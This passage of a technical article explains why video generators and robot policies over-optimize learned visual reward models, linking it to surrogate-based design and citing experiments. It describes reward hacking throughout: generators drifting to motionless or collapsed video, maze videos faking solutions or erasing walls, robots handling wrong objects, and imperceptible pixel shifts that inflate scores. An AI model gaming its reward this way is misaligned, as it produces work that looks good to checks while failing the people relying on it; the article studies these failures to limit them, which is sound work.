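# Limiting over-optimization of learned visual rewards with methods from surrogate-based design

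## Learned visual rewards and surrogate-based design: the shared problem

A learned visual reward is a model, trained on images or videos, that gives a picture or clip a numerical score for how good it is or how well a task went. Developers use these models to train other systems, chiefly video generators and robot policies (programs that pick a robot's next movement). Engineers who design proteins, materials and machines similarly replace a slow experiment with a fitted predictor, which they call a surrogate. A learned visual reward is one kind of surrogate. Both groups run into over-optimization, where pushing the surrogate's score up past some point stops improving the thing people wanted or makes it worse.

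LongCat-Video, a 13.6-billion-parameter video generator from the Chinese company Meituan, is a typical case. After ordinary training, its developers tuned it by generating a group of videos for each text prompt, rating them with scorers, and updating the generator to make the better-rated ones more likely. One of the scorers, HPSv3, rates still images, so the developers ran it on each frame and averaged the results. This average doesn't measure movement, and the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) shows a generator trained on HPSv3 alone drifting toward static video. The team added a motion scorer to counter this, but it favoured particular colours, so they fed it grayscale footage.

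### The kinds of scorer

Most scorers for generated video are preference models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, built one that later papers use under the name VideoAlign. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 text-to-video generators and hired annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos, each pair made for the same prompt. The annotators marked a winner or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The model takes a single video with its prompt and outputs a score for each of these three criteria. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes newer scorers that also cover physics and subject identity.

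A preference model is trained on the differences between scores. In the basic version, the loss for a pair is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), where r is the model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, but adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. The scores therefore have an order and a spacing but no natural zero, which makes it hard to say how much the model overrates a video. Liu and colleagues also had the same annotators' ratings of each video from 1 to 5, but a model trained to predict those ratings matched held-out preferences less well than a model trained on the preferences, at every dataset size.

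For robots, a learned visual reward measures success or progress. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 45,000 scored recordings of real robots. Public collections of such recordings contain mostly successes, so the team created failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out or by cutting successful videos short. Each model takes a video of a whole episode as input and returns a grade from 1 to 5. They chose grades over pass/fail after tests in simulation, where policies trained on a learned pass/fail score did markedly worse.

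*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. The model estimates progress and success at every frame and, given two videos, predicts which attempt did the task better. In an expert demonstration T frames long, frame t gets the progress label t/T. Failed attempts usually have no progress label, and the model learns from them through comparison with successful ones.

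Learned visual rewards can also judge software agents that complete tasks by clicking and typing. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 53,000 screen recordings, each paired with an instruction and a verdict. The model's input is the instruction and one screenshot per action, without the agent's reasoning or commands, and its output is whether the agent did what the instruction asked. It was 84.7% accurate on their test set.

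A video generator can serve as a reward. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a generator on footage of robots handling objects and has it produce a clip of the task going well. The generator's encoder turns that clip and the agent's recent frames into two vectors. The reward is the cosine similarity of these vectors, plus a frame-level term and any reward the environment already supplies. A related method, Diffusion Reward, starts from a video model trained on expert footage and rewards the agent when the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that the model can continue the scene with confidence. Both methods use likeness to what the generator would produce as a proxy for quality, without anyone grading the attempts.

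### One function to maximize, another to query

A candidate x can be a design, a generated video, or a robot's execution of a task. Its ground truth f(x) is the quality people actually want, which they can measure with human raters, physical trials or the state of a simulator. The surrogate's score is f̂(x). The aim is to find the x that maximizes f(x), but each evaluation of f takes time or money, so the search uses f̂ instead, perhaps millions of times.

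*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) defines two measures of surrogate failure. Over-prediction is the amount by which f̂(x) exceeds f(x). Regret is the true quality lost by choosing the candidate with the highest surrogate score instead of the best one in the pool. Suppose three videos deserve ratings of 6, 7 and 5, and the scorer gives them 6.2, 6.8 and 7.4. The third video has the highest score, so choosing it gives an over-prediction of 7.4 − 5 = 2.4 and a regret of 7 − 5 = 2, even though the other two scores are each off by only 0.2. For a preference model, over-prediction is meaningful only after the model's scores are mapped onto the rating scale. Regret doesn't require this mapping because it uses the surrogate only to choose a candidate.

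### Four ways of optimizing against a scorer

Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates from the initial policy (the generator or robot policy before any optimization against the scorer), scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. A larger N optimizes more strongly against the scorer. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) also use this idea during training in *DanceGRPO*. They trained on only the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring images from pools of up to 256 per prompt, and larger pools made learning faster.

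A scorer built as a neural network also has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score most. Designers apply it directly to the candidate, repeating the step x ← x + η∇f̂(x) with a small step size η. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, take 50 such steps from a known design. In video generation, the gradient passes from the score back through the denoising steps that turn random noise into a picture, and into the generator's weights. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) names DRaFT, AlignProp and VADER as methods that work this way. Some scorers shorten the path by reading the generator's latents, the compressed arrays from which it decodes the final pixels. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a set-up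 in *CoRe* in which the gradient passes through a single denoising step. Developers disagree about whether to use the gradient. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), on a commercial generator, reports that direct maximization beat three alternatives, including reinforcement learning, while Xue and colleagues object that it needs a differentiable scorer and a lot of memory for video.

Reinforcement learning needs only scores from the scorer. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version common in this field, the generator makes G videos for one prompt and the scorer returns r₁ to r_G. Each video then gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation), and the update makes the denoising steps behind high-advantage videos more likely. Xue and colleagues used GRPO to raise the VideoAlign motion score of HunyuanVideo, an open generator, from 1.37 to 3.85. Human artists who compared outputs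 for 200 prompts preferred the trained version, so optimizing for a scorer can improve real quality. The LongCat team found that in generators like theirs, the random noise added during sampling, multiplied by the advantage, approximates the gradient of the reward. An optimizer without access to the scorer's gradient can therefore still follow it, though more noisily.

The fourth method adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the initial policy. In the form Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes

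E[f̂(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where y is a prompt, p is the policy under training, p₀ is the initial policy, and the average runs over prompts and over the videos p makes for them. The exact solution is p(x|y) ∝ p₀(x|y) · exp(f̂(x, y)/β). With β = 1, one extra point of score makes a video about 2.7 times more likely relative to its rivals; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. A video that the initial policy could never produce stays impossible at any β. LongCat-Video's training includes such a penalty, and so does *KVPO* (2026), a training method for generators that build long videos piece by piece. Xue and colleagues left it out by default because they saw little difference without it.

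### Design from a fixed dataset

Protein engineers often want a sequence that makes a protein glow as brightly as possible. Directed evolution, the traditional method, mutates a parent protein, measures the variants in the laboratory, keeps the best and repeats. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, consider replacing the measurements with a regression model and searching over sequences on a computer. They worry that such models predict erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. A search that only maximizes predicted brightness may reach such inputs and return a sequence that would not even fold.

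The strict version of this problem is offline model-based optimization. The algorithm receives a fixed set of past designs with their measured values and must propose a better design without making new measurements. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of standard tasks for it. In one task, the data cover 21,263 superconductors, each described by 86 numbers for its mix of elements, and the goal is to find a material with a high critical temperature, the temperature below which it superconducts. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that most methods still begin by fitting f̂ with least squares.

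Online methods such as Bayesian optimization can use optimistic predictions because they measure each promising design and correct the model when a prediction is wrong. Offline methods take no new measurements, so these errors go uncorrected. A design better than every known one usually has to differ from them somewhat, so staying close to the data is safe but can rule out improvements. Sometimes a new design can improve on the known ones by recombining their parts. If a design's quality is the sum of contributions from separate parts, and the dataset contains the best version of each part in different designs, a search can combine those versions without relying on predictions about unseen parts.

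The two fields line up as follows.

| | Protein or material design | Generated video | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate x | Sequence or chemical formula | Video made for a prompt | Recording of one attempt |
| Ground truth f | Laboratory measurement | Human rating or comparison | Task completion in a physical trial or a simulator |
| Surrogate f̂ | Regression model | Preference model | Success or progress model |
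| Example of training data | 21,263 measured superconductors | 182,000 compared pairs | 45,000 scored episodes |
| What the search changes | The design itself | The generator's weights | The policy's weights |
| Usual starting point | A known design | The pretrained generator | A policy trained on demonstrations |
| An overrated candidate | A sequence that does not fold | Handsome frames with no motion | A task done on the wrong object |

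### Where the match is imperfect

A design campaign can succeed with one good molecule, but visual training has to produce a policy that does well on average over many prompts or scenes. This changes which errors matter. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so if a scorer overrates every video for some prompt by the same amount, the error cancels. An error that recurs across prompts, such as scoring still videos too highly, pushes every update in the same direction. The trained policy is also harder to check, because a laboratory can check its chosen protein by synthesizing it, while a policy has to be sampled many times to find out how it behaves.

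The scorer also reads pixels, which give only partial information about a robot's task. In the superconductor task, the 86 numbers are the design itself, but a camera shows one view of a scene, and two different states of the world can look alike in it. Liang and colleagues point out that direct information about the state is often unavailable on real robots. A simulator has this information, so rewards based on pixels can be compared with rewards based on the true state. In a simulated drawer task from *CriticHack* (2026), training on either Robometer or RoboReward raised both successes and wrong-object failures, while training on the simulator's own record of completion raised successes but not wrong-object failures. Computer use has the same problem, since a screenshot may not show whether a file was saved correctly. Generated video mostly avoids it because the video is the whole candidate,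 and a human rater sees the same frames that are available to the scorer.

The third difference is an advantage for visual training. Offline model-based optimization forbids new measurements, but a video developer can usually hire more annotators, and a roboticist can watch the robot and grade it, as people did for the human-reward baseline in Lee and colleagues' experiments. However, Xue and colleagues always train on more than 10,000 prompts, with a group of samples for each, and nobody pays people to rate all of those samples. Visual training therefore falls between the offline and online settings, because developers can afford new ground-truth ratings for some queries but far from all of them.

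The word "oracle" is used inconsistently across these fields. Brookes and colleagues use it for the learned predictor that replaces the laboratory, while Ma and Zhao use it for the laboratory, or whatever true evaluation the predictor replaces. In the visual literature, *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) calls VideoAlign, a learned scorer, its reward oracle. Calling the predictor the "surrogate" and the thing it predicts the "ground truth" avoids this confusion. The distinction matters even within *Design-Bench*, whose "ground-truth oracle" for superconductors is itself a random forest fitted to data. Trabucco and colleagues openly accept this as a compromise for a practical benchmark, but it means that a winning material on that task has satisfied a second surrogate and has not been tested physically.

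## Why choosing high scores also chooses the scorer's mistakes

Even a scorer whose errors average out to zero tends to overrate the candidate it scores highest. A candidate can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer erred in its favour, and choosing the highest score favours both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decision analysis. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased.

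Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero, and independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that amount. This expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when the values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original article gave 0.22 for values 1 apart because of a simulation error, so it understated the problem in that case.

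### How much of a high score is real

Suppose a model generates 100 videos for one prompt. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scorer's error is independent of quality and has the same standard deviation. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top pick (the video with the highest score) scores about 0.35 above average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this. The top pick's quality is about 0.18 above average, and its over-prediction is also about 0.18. The truly best of the 100 videos would be about 0.25 above average in quality, so the regret is about 0.07.

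The half comes from the two variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. With an error that averages zero, it reads

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the fraction drops from a half to a fifth. The top pick now scores 0.56 above average, but its quality is only 0.11 above average. The less accurate scorer's top pick therefore has a higher score but lower quality.

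Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, the adjustment multiplies each score's distance from the average by the fraction above. When the errors are equally large for all candidates, this corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. When some candidates have larger errors than others, it pulls their scores more strongly toward the average, so a modest score with a small error can rank above a high score with a large one. The adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are.

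Ma and Zhao bound how fast the over-prediction grows with the number of candidates, N. They assume the scorer's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest of N such errors has an expected value of at most 2σ√(ln N). The top pick's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool, so its expected over-prediction has the same bound.

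The lower bound assumes N equally good candidates with independent normal errors, so the top pick is the candidate with the largest error. Let q be the level that a single error exceeds with probability 1/N. At least one of the N errors exceeds q with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is always more than 63%, so the expected over-prediction is at least 0.63q. For N ≥ 43, q is at least σ√(ln N), so both bounds grow at the same rate. With σ = 0.1 and N = 100, the lower bound is about 0.15 and the upper bound about 0.43.

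This growth is slow. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln N, which raises its square root by 41%. If the errors are correlated, as they probably are for near-identical videos from one prompt, the effective number of candidates is smaller than N and the growth is even slower.

This kind of noise makes the score a poor predictor of true quality, but it doesn't make true quality fall. In the example, the top pick's true quality rises from 0.18 above average with 100 candidates to 0.27 with 10,000. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, in which expected true quality always rises with the score. But true reward did fall in their experiments, so something other than independent, well-behaved noise must have caused the drop.

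Errors that average zero can do harm if their size depends on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs a case in which quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact for candidates whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre ones in between, its error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Keeping only candidates that score above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to about 0.32, because nearly every candidate that scores above 4 is a mediocre one with a large positive error.

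### Errors that grow away from the data

A search that moves away from the training data can do worse. Suppose a design has one adjustable number x and its true quality is f(x) = x − x²/4. A designer has measured designs with x between −0.2 and 0.2. In this range x²/4 never exceeds 0.01, so the straight line f̂(x) = x explains more than 99% of the variance in quality among new designs from the same range.

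Gradient ascent on f̂ with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to x at every step, because the line's slope is 1 everywhere. The search reaches the true peak at x = 2 after 20 steps and continues to x = 4 after 40.

| x | Surrogate's score | Ground truth | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The score rises by the same amount at every step, so it doesn't show the peak. More measurements between −0.2 and 0.2 would hardly change the line, which already fits there. The over-prediction is x²/4, so it grows with the square of the distance from the data, whereas noise adds only roughly √(ln N).

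Gao and colleagues describe a realistic example for text. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, even when the extra length no longer helps.

A search can exploit a scorer's errors in many more ways when it changes an image or video than when it changes a single number x. Trabucco and colleagues note that valid designs often occupy only a thin region of a high-dimensional input space, so a search that follows the surrogate's errors soon leaves that region. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Suppose the score wrongly rises with each of them, at a slope of 0.001. Raising every number by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then adds almost 8 points to the score, and few viewers would notice the change.

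### Reweighting under a KL penalty

Training a policy changes how often it produces each kind of output. Write τ for a rollout (one execution or sample), r(τ) for its score, π₀ for the initial policy and π for the policy under training. The KL distance between the two policies is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In this notation, the penalized objective from the previous section is the average of r under π minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). To find the best π, define a new distribution

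π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)e^{r(τ)/β} / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore π\*, as stated without proof in the previous section.

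Now sort the rollouts into classes, such as successes and various kinds of failure. A class's new share is its old share times the average of e^{r/β} within the class, divided by the average of e^{r/β} over all rollouts. When β is large, so that optimization is weak, e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

old share × [1 + (class mean score − overall mean score)/β].

Under weak optimization, a class grows exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. *CriticHack* uses this rule to explain why robots in its drawer and stacking tasks learned to handle the wrong object. GRPO similarly compares scores with the mean within each group of videos.

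A failure can therefore become more common even if the scorer correctly ranks it below success. Suppose an initial generator makes 20% good videos, which score 0.8, 20% attractive but motionless videos, which score 0.7, and 60% poor videos, which score 0.2. The mean score is 0.42, so both the good and the motionless videos score above average.

| | Score | Initial share | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
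|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 20% | 37% | 73% | 99% |
| Motionless | 0.7 | 20% | 30% | 27% | under 1% |
| Poor | 0.2 | 60% | 33% | under 1% | 0% |

At β = 0.5, good and motionless videos both become more common, and poor ones become less common. The share of good videos nearly doubles, but the share of motionless ones also rises from a fifth to almost a third, which a developer who tracked only the good videos might miss. At β = 0.02, good videos have replaced the rest.

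That good outcome depends on the highest scores. If the motionless videos' mean stays at 0.7 but one in ten of them scores 0.9, almost nothing changes at β = 0.5. At β = 0.02, however, motionless videos make up about 94% of the output and good ones about 6%, because strong optimization favours whichever class has the top scores, even if few rollouts reach them. The same scorer and initial generator can therefore produce an improvement under light optimization and a collapse under heavy optimization.

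### How true reward changes with KL distance

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward R followed these curves:

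- best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the KL distance is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for N = 100. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The team chose the first curve after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then held in a new experiment with N up to 60,000.

The quadratic example gives a curve of the same form as the best-of-N curve. The initial policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting this distribution by e^{x/β} shifts its mean to 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged, at a KL distance of 1/(2β²). If d is the square root of this distance, the mean of x, which is also the mean score, is √2·d. The average ground truth changes by √2·d − d²/2, which is d(a − b·d) with a = √2 and b = 1/2. It peaks at 2 nats, where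 the mean of x is 2, and returns to its starting level at 8 nats, where the mean of x is 4. A surrogate can produce such a curve even if it is accurate near the data and misses only one bend further out.

Gao and colleagues interpret their constants similarly. They attribute the difference between a and the slope of the surrogate's score to noise, and they expect b to come mostly from failures on out-of-distribution text. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL distance.

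They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-N for the same gain. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, so KL distances can't be compared between methods. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. It made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. The team warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but the DanceGRPO developers also saw little difference without the penalty.

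*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, and had half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

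The effect of the amount of training data remained unclear until *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a limit that depends on it. In the paper's model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL distance K from one that chooses without regard to quality can gain at most σ√(2K), which explains the initial rise with d. The training data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The gain therefore grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, and increasing the KL distance beyond about log M brings no further benefit.

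They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward reached by best-of-N closely followed √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for labels without noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. If √(log M) also held for video, doubling VideoAlign's 182,000 comparisons would raise the highest gold reward by about 3%.

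The derivation explains why true quality rises and why it reaches a limit, but not why it then falls. It assumes a scorer that gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons, which is the kind of adjusted estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. With such a scorer, a policy's average score always equals its average true quality, so over-optimization can't occur. This equality isn't guaranteed when the scorer is a neural network fitted to preferences.

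### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is useful only if very high scores are rare enough under the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the initial policy, with no gain in true quality.

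With a heavy-tailed score distribution, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the initial policy by producing enormous scores very rarely. Suppose that under the initial policy a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion samples. A policy that produces them 1% of the time has an average score about 15 points higher, at a KL distance of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 samples, the average gain is still about 15 points, but the KL distance drops to 0.0003 nats. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take at least 112 nats. With the heavy tail, the constant Z in the reweighting formula is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

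If these huge scores are errors, nearly all of the policy's output is as good as before and the rest is probably worthless. The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL distance would grow together. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

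Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open language reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was very improbable, so producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, but on this evidence heavy tails are not the usual cause of over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao's team saw came from errors that depend on quality, since pushing for a high error can bring out features that people dislike.

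A score with an upper limit rules out the heavy-tailed failure. RoboReward's grades stop at 5 and Robometer's success estimate is a probability, so neither can give a rare rollout an enormous score. Developers can also clip an unbounded score, but Kwa and colleagues warn against this where the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. A trading agent, for example, would then disregard huge losses. But limiting the score does not protect against ordinary reweighting, since the motionless videos in the example came to dominate with scores no higher than 0.9.

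## What over-optimization looks like in generated video and robot behaviour

The motionless videos in that example were invented, but real generators also gradually produce videos with less motion when developers optimize them against a fixed scorer. Su and colleagues recorded this step by step. They trained a scorer on preference pairs, froze it, and used its gradient to tune Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open text-to-video generator. The scorer takes the generator's latents as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

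In one run with no constraint keeping the generator close to real footage, the score climbed to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The decoded videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. Anyone who decodes a few samples will notice a failure like this.

In another run, as an anchor, the generator also kept training on real videos with its original loss. The damage came more slowly and was harder to see.

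| Step | Score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The three columns on the right come from VBench, a widely used set of automatic measures for generated video. Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos that count as moving. Its drop from 68.06 to 27.78 means that the number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20 out of the team's 72 test videos. Imaging quality fell by less than four points, so single frames probably still looked acceptable. Subject consistency, which compares the main subject from frame to frame, rose because little changes in a still video.

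As the videos got worse, the scorer also rated generated latents further above real ones, which was a warning sign. The average scores were 0.666 for generated latents and 0.551 for real ones at the start, and 0.781 and 0.540 by step 1,000. The generated samples had moved closer together in the scorer's internal features. In a larger set of samples from a fixed-scorer run, Su and colleagues found that only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours in these features came from the other group, real or generated. The generator had moved almost entirely outside the scorer's training data.

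The effects at a given step vary between runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, motion in a fixed-scorer run is almost unchanged at step 500, but imaging quality has fallen to 60. A plot of anchored training shows no clear rise in score over 2,500 updates. The same set-up can therefore reduce sharpness instead of motion, and an anchor can restrict the generator so much that it learns little from the scorer.

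### Why scoring latents speeds up exploitation

Scoring latents avoids decoding every video, but Su and colleagues give three reasons why it also makes the scorer easier to exploit. Latents are continuous, so a slight change in one channel can move the score, whereas a language model has to replace a whole token. With no decoder between the generator and the scorer, the generator's internal values affect the score directly. Finally, the gradient has a short path to the generator's weights. It passes through a single denoising step and, because the scorer is built on the generator's network, through the same features that determine the score.

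Pixels are also continuous, so the first reason explains why video is more exposed than text but explains less about latents in particular. The experiments don't separate the three effects. Latent scoring also makes early signs of trouble easy to miss, because the scorer works on noisy intermediate states that nobody normally decodes.

### Loss of motion

Scorers built for still images can reduce motion in generated video, as the LongCat-Video team found with HPSv3. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports a similar effect with ImageReward, another still-image scorer. Applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames of each video, instead of only the last frame, lowered the motion measure by more than 10 percentage points.

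Scorers built for video can have the same weakness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) took clips produced by editing models and made three altered copies of each. One copy repeated every second frame and another every fourth, which makes movement choppy, and the third froze on the first frame. They then counted how often an altered copy got the highest score of the four.

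Choosing at random would pick an altered copy 75% of the time. VideoScore picked one in 80% of cases and VideoAlign (called VideoReward in the paper) in 76%, so their overall scores barely reflected the missing motion. VideoAlign's separate score for motion quality did worse than chance, ranking an altered copy highest in 98% of cases. It averaged −0.65 for the original clips and −0.13 for the frozen ones, probably because it mostly reflects smoothness and a frozen clip has no jerks or distortions.

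The team also tested a composite of standard editing metrics, and an altered copy scored best in 97% of cases. Part of the composite measures how well each frame matches the next. Freezing a clip cuts one of these errors from 33.20 to 0.03, so a frozen clip scores as almost perfectly consistent. Removing the frame-matching terms lowered the 97% figure to 62%. By contrast, 25 human raters chose the original over the mildest alteration in 96% of votes.

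Training on the composite's gradient cut motion by 61% on the editing model UniVideo, while slightly improving a measure of how well the frames matched the text. On a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, it raised motion by 19%. Training against VideoScore reduced motion on both models, by 21% and 42%. Best-of-N sampling caused no comparable loss of motion, probably because it can only choose among videos the initial generator already makes, and few of those are frozen.

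A scorer's bias is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict the result of training. Xue and colleagues trained on VideoAlign's motion score and got videos that artists preferred, even though the same score favoured frozen clips in Li's test.

### Loss of variety and a drift in style

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares several scorers on the generator that Su and colleagues used. It measures quality with VBench-2.0, a newer suite of 18 metrics grouped under creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. Training on PickScore, which learned from people's choices between still images, soon lowered the overall VBench-2.0 score far below that of the untuned generator. Training on VideoAlign raised the score at first, but it then gradually declined.

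The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, so it leaves out the later decline.

| Scorer used in training | Overall | Creativity | Physics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 | 52.4 |

Optimizing for PickScore halved diversity, the degree to which generated samples differ from one another, and gave the videos styles that the prompts didn't specify. VideoAlign's best checkpoint came at step 500. Its overall gain of 0.56 points combines a rise of almost 6 points in physics with a loss of about 4 in creativity. Some of that gain may be chance, since it is only about twice the standard deviation across repeated runs of the paper's own method (0.26), and each rival scorer was run only once.

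That method asks a general vision-language model several questions about each video and trains on the answers and explanations. It scored 55.38, the highest in the comparison, but it also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. A variant with longer explanations scored 54.25 after 1,000 steps, 54.85 after 2,000 and 51.89 after 3,000. Problems appeared sooner when the team trained on physics questions alone. The physics score rose to 56.28, but creativity fell to 37.04 and the overall score dropped below that of the untuned generator.

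The visible effects of over-optimization depend on the type of scorer. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a study of image generators in which scorers that rated beauty or general preference led to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. In the same study, scorers that rated how well images matched the prompt led to deformed objects, such as lettering distorted in ways that raised a text-recognition score.

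A developer can't tell from the training score how much of this damage has occurred. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with each of seven methods until its aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the results on 12 other measures. One of these, FID, which estimates how much a set of images differs from a reference set, ranged from 49 for the team's own method to 101 for the worst. One method slightly increased the variety of the images, while another cut it by a fifth.

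### Videos that look right and are wrong

Mazes make a useful test because a program can check the answer. *Wan-R1* (2026) trains a video generator to show an agent solving a maze, and it first used a vision-language model to judge whether each video did so. The generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along plausible but incorrect paths, because the scorer responded to signs of purposeful movement without checking the route.

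Replacing the learned scorer with a programmed check fixed this problem but exposed another. If the check covered only the agent's path, the generator could score well by changing the maze in later frames, for example by removing a wall. The check was exact but didn't measure changes to the maze, so the team had to add a term that penalized them.

### False successes in robot training

In robot training, the scorer often rates an attempt and also determines when it ends. Liang and colleagues trained a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a table. They left the pretrained policy π0 unchanged and trained a second, smaller policy to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. When the scorer signalled success, the attempt ended and the smaller policy received the only positive reward available.

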